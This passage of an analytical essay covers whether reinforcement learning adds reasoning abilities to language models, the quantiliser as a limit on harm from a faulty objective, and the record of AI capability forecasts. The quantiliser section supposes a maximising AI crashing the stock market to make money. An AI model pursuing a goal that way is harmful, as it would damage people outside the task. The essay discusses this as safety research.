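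Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning for 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve more problems than its base model.

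Some later results are consistent with this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but that the base model solved more problems when both were given 64 attempts. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites a finding that even spurious rewards improved one family of mathematics models, which is hard to explain unless the models already had the ability.

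Others disagree. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That is a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed dozens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a stronger test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a string to a single letter. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution did not fit in the space the model had. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but afterward it could reliably solve such problems within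 16 attempts.

The trained model had learned to merge several steps into one. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". It had practised only on the three easier levels, and the shortcuts it learned there also worked on the harder ones. A similar result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when it simplified logic circuits.

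This also shows that easier problems can teach a model the steps it is missing for harder ones. This helps because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem that a model never solves in training gives it no successful attempt to learn from.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. The test problems combined these two operations in sequences of two to four steps. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations before reinforcement learning.

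| Model and worked examples | Before: 1 attempt | Before: 64 attempts | After: 1 attempt | After: 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Without worked examples, both models performed each operation perfectly on its own but solved none of the combined test problems. Only Gemma improved with reinforcement learning. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning. At a rate that low, zero successes on the 150 test problems would not be surprising, so the test could not distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one.

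The whole dispute has the same difficulty, because language models normally give every string some probability, so a base model would eventually produce any answer by chance. A "new" ability can only mean one that the base model would almost never show in any practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in controlled tasks, when the model solves some problems often enough to build towards solving the others. Yue and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning often fails to add abilities.

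### Limiting selection with a quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser to limit the harm from a faulty score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan, even if it crashed the market, whereas a quantiliser would pick at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution of plans.

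Picking from the top fraction makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm

Suppose the baseline consists of plans that human traders would make, and one in ten million would cause a crash costing £100 billion. The baseline's expected harm is £10,000 per plan. If q is one in 1,000, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most £10 million per plan, and its chance of causing a crash is at most one in 10,000. The quantiliser reaches these limits only if every plan that causes a crash is in the top thousandth.

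This quantiliser averages 11.4 bits of optimisation power, slightly more than the 10.8 for the best of 1,000 draws. Best-of-n selection has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, since 1,000 draws can't make any plan more than 1,000 times as likely. The quantiliser averages more bits because it gives the top-ranked plans as much probability as that limit allows.

The guarantee applies to a single choice, so if the AI makes 1,000 such trades, the chance of at least one crash could reach nearly 10 per cent. The guarantee also weakens as the task gets harder. If human traders would find a good enough plan only once in a trillion attempts, q has to be about one in a trillion for the quantiliser to succeed reliably. The top fraction could then consist entirely of plans that cause a crash.

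## Forecasts of AI capability drawn from the definition

Yudkowsky's definition is little help in forecasting what a model will do before it is built. Anyone with access to a language model can measure how many bits of selection it takes to get a good answer from it, but a forecaster can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet. The definition also doesn't imply whether, when or how anyone will build capable AI.

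We can use the definition to predict results if we assume a goal and a level of skill. An observer can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without knowing his moves. Similarly, if an AI in 2030 is trying to win at chess and is far stronger than its opponent, it will probably win. But here we have assumed that the AI will be that strong by 2030, which is what a forecaster wants to find out.

People who use the definition to forecast AI also rely on other premises, such as claims about how similar human brains are to each other or how quickly an AI could improve itself. A forecast may turn out to be correct entirely because of those premises.

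### The distance from an ordinary person to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008), Yudkowsky drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end and a lot of empty space to their right. He put the two humans almost together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram in 2006, told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

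The essay gives no dates, but people came to read its diagram as a forecast. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) used the diagram to argue about how AI would progress. If the gap between the two humans on it is trivial, AI should cross that gap quickly.

On that reading the forecast was too fast, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance. He said it was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. It is hard to be more exact because chatbots' abilities are too uneven to place clearly on the line.

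The size of the gap also depends on the scale used. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating of about 2850 is some 1,850 points above a typical player's 1000, but only about 770 points below the engine Stockfish 15's rating of about 3620.

Yudkowsky's claim was about the space of brain designs, and he didn't derive it from his definition. Optimisation power measures results, and one of two nearly identical brains can achieve much rarer results than the other. We can get a forecast from the diagram only by assuming that a small difference in design takes little time to engineer, and that assumption failed for language models.

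### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement that future events would settle. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that they disagreed on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score under time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 per cent.

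Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because his probability was twice Christiano's. If not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and a reader of Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result. The systems did not solve that year's hardest problem.

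A 2022 forecasting tournament included a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities from the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The last column of the table converts each probability into bits, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise (bits) |
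|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 |

Yudkowsky made the best forecast, although he also thought a gold medal was unlikely. He reached 16 per cent by doubling the roughly 8 per cent given on the forecasting site Metaculus, and said he would have to look into the question before going higher. His reasoning did not involve search spaces or bits. Christiano wrote that the result would not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", partly because both men were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems.

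The most useful argument in the discussion came from a reader who had been on the jury of a harder contest and based the forecast on knowledge of the exam. The reader argued that programs could probably already solve most of the geometry problems by turning them into algebra. When a contest had two geometry problems, an AI would need only the easiest combinatorics problem and one more from algebra or number theory to have a chance of gold.

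Christiano had also written that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI from about 30 to 50 per cent, because losing would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than smooth growth in scale. One result is weak evidence for so large a change, and he noted that neither of them had studied the question carefully.

### How general chatbots were in August 2025

In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares called it a reasonable guess that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. They suspected that it had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, where a child would use deeper ones. They didn't know whether more scale would be enough to close the gap, or whether that would take one new algorithm or four.

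Models improved enormously over the next 15 months, including on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That doesn't show that the guess was wrong, because the guess was about GPT-5, not its successors, and about how the model reached its answers, which test scores measure only indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares also allowed for anything from a little more scale to four breakthroughs, so almost any rate of progress would have fit what they wrote.

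They acknowledge that the book's warnings rest on simpler claims, such as that AI will at some point surpass humans, rather than on a complex theory of intelligence. That claim has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong by any particular year. Their caution about dates is reasonable, but it means the forecast can't count as a success or a failure for the definition.

Yudkowsky's older forecasts don't help much either. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 passage in which he dismissed a projection that nanotechnology would arrive around 2035 as out of date, because of recent advances in moving single atoms. He wrote that nine years before he published the definition, and the critic who collected such examples later called them cherry-picked.

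### Whether AI advances fastest where checking is cheap

Viewing intelligence as search suggests the testable prediction that AI should advance fastest where it is easy to check whether an attempt has hit the target. A system with a reliable checker can make a million attempts and keep the one that works, while a system without one may produce an excellent answer and be unable to identify it.

Mathematics became the best example in 2026. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI's computer-checked proof for the million-dollar Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single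 agent.

More proofs followed quickly. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean by the next day. By then, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

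Judging which research is worth doing is much harder to check. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs, and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, while an experienced researcher would agree with them about 77 per cent of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). The newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

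Small differences in judgement matter a great deal when a system chooses from many candidates. Suppose an AI writes 1,024 research proposals and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win ten comparisons. If the judge picks the better proposal with probability a each time, the best one wins the tournament with probability a¹⁰, which is a gain of 10 log₂(2a) bits over tossing coins.

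| Judge's accuracy | Chance that the best proposal wins | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 60% (the best model on TASTE) | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| 77% (a human researcher) | 7.3% | 6.2 |
| 100% (a perfect checker) | 100% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard and that the researchers' labels are correct. Under those assumptions, generating more proposals would barely help an AI that judges as poorly as the best model on TASTE.

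TASTE is too small to be strong evidence on its own. Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, and would often be off from that by five or more, so the best model's score of about 55 could be partly luck. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels are also human preferences, because Anthropic says human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

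Forecasting also tests the hypothesis. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Thousands of past questions have known answers, so developers can easily check a system's forecasts. Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash, are harder to check. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won. The hypothesis implies that AI should be slower to match people on such questions, and Alexander lists them among the open problems.

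### Training data and rewards as rival explanations

Language models learned to hold a conversation and write essays before they were good at mathematics, even though no program can reliably tell a good essay from a bad one. GPT-4, for example, scored higher for reading and writing than for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale. So ease of checking can't be the only thing that determines how early models gain an ability. The obvious explanation for their early progress in writing is that companies had an enormous amount of human writing to train on.

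Training data might also explain much of the contrast between proofs and research judgement. Textbooks and journals contain many worked proofs, whereas researchers rarely write down why they preferred one proposal to another. But training data alone doesn't explain proofs that nobody had written before. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

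The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is harder to assess. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea had removed much of the search space before the 10,000 agents started.

Training rewards offer a different kind of rival explanation. Companies train models heavily on mathematics and code because a program can grade the answers, and models improve at what they are trained on. Checking still matters in this explanation, but during training, and a trained model might then find a proof on its first attempt. Investment also plays a part. Christiano wrote in 2022 that investment in theorem proving had historically been low, so some of the later progress may have come from companies deciding to work on it.

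Researchers could separate these explanations by taking two kinds of question that are equally common in the training data, and that no company has specially trained its models on, and giving the AI a checker for only one kind. If the AI improved much faster on that kind with the same number of attempts at each, that would be good evidence for the search hypothesis. The comparison between proofs and TASTE is weaker evidence, because the two differ in data, rewards and investment as well as in how easy they are to check.

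The hypothesis doesn't follow from the definition, even if it is right. A proof and a brilliant research proposal could be equally rare, and so score the same number of bits, but only the proof is easy to recognise. The hypothesis comes from the added premise that developers improve AI by generating many attempts and selecting among them.

### Forecasts from trends and panels

Most AI forecasts extend a trend or take the median of many people's judgements, rather than starting from a theory of intelligence. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table lists some of the forecasts he discusses alongside three from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

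| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
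| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 82% |

Epoch AI's respondents did much better than Todd's summary suggests, though they were forecasting only to the end of 2025. Forecasts have also erred in both directions. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous site, lists four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site tracks the loudest public predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated.

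AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium kind in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself had given a 7 per cent chance of it happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

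Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes, neither of which concerns the definition of intelligence. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to the earlier trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar error in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that the best model completes 80 per cent of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

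Extending the recent trend would have given a higher figure than the experts' 3.4 hours, which amounts to a doubling every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes Kokotajlo's revised estimate that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 6 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast the same figure, and in October he thought it was on track.

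Extrapolating trends has worked well in other areas too. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

A trend is less useful for forecasting when nobody knows which value matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they don't know what time horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite one would, so they also began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those engineers' work. Their forecasts have changed quickly. Between about January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,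 thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looks much further ahead. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

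The panel's milestone is broader than the one Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, so both forecasts could be right, but the gap of more than 20 years suggests that they disagree deeply about how much AI research done by AI will speed up progress. The panel underestimated AI progress in mathematics and software, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than its median, but a weaker one for occupations where checking whether someone did the job well is slow or expensive.

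A good record on short-term questions is also little help in judging who is right on the larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the tournament's first 38 settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero.
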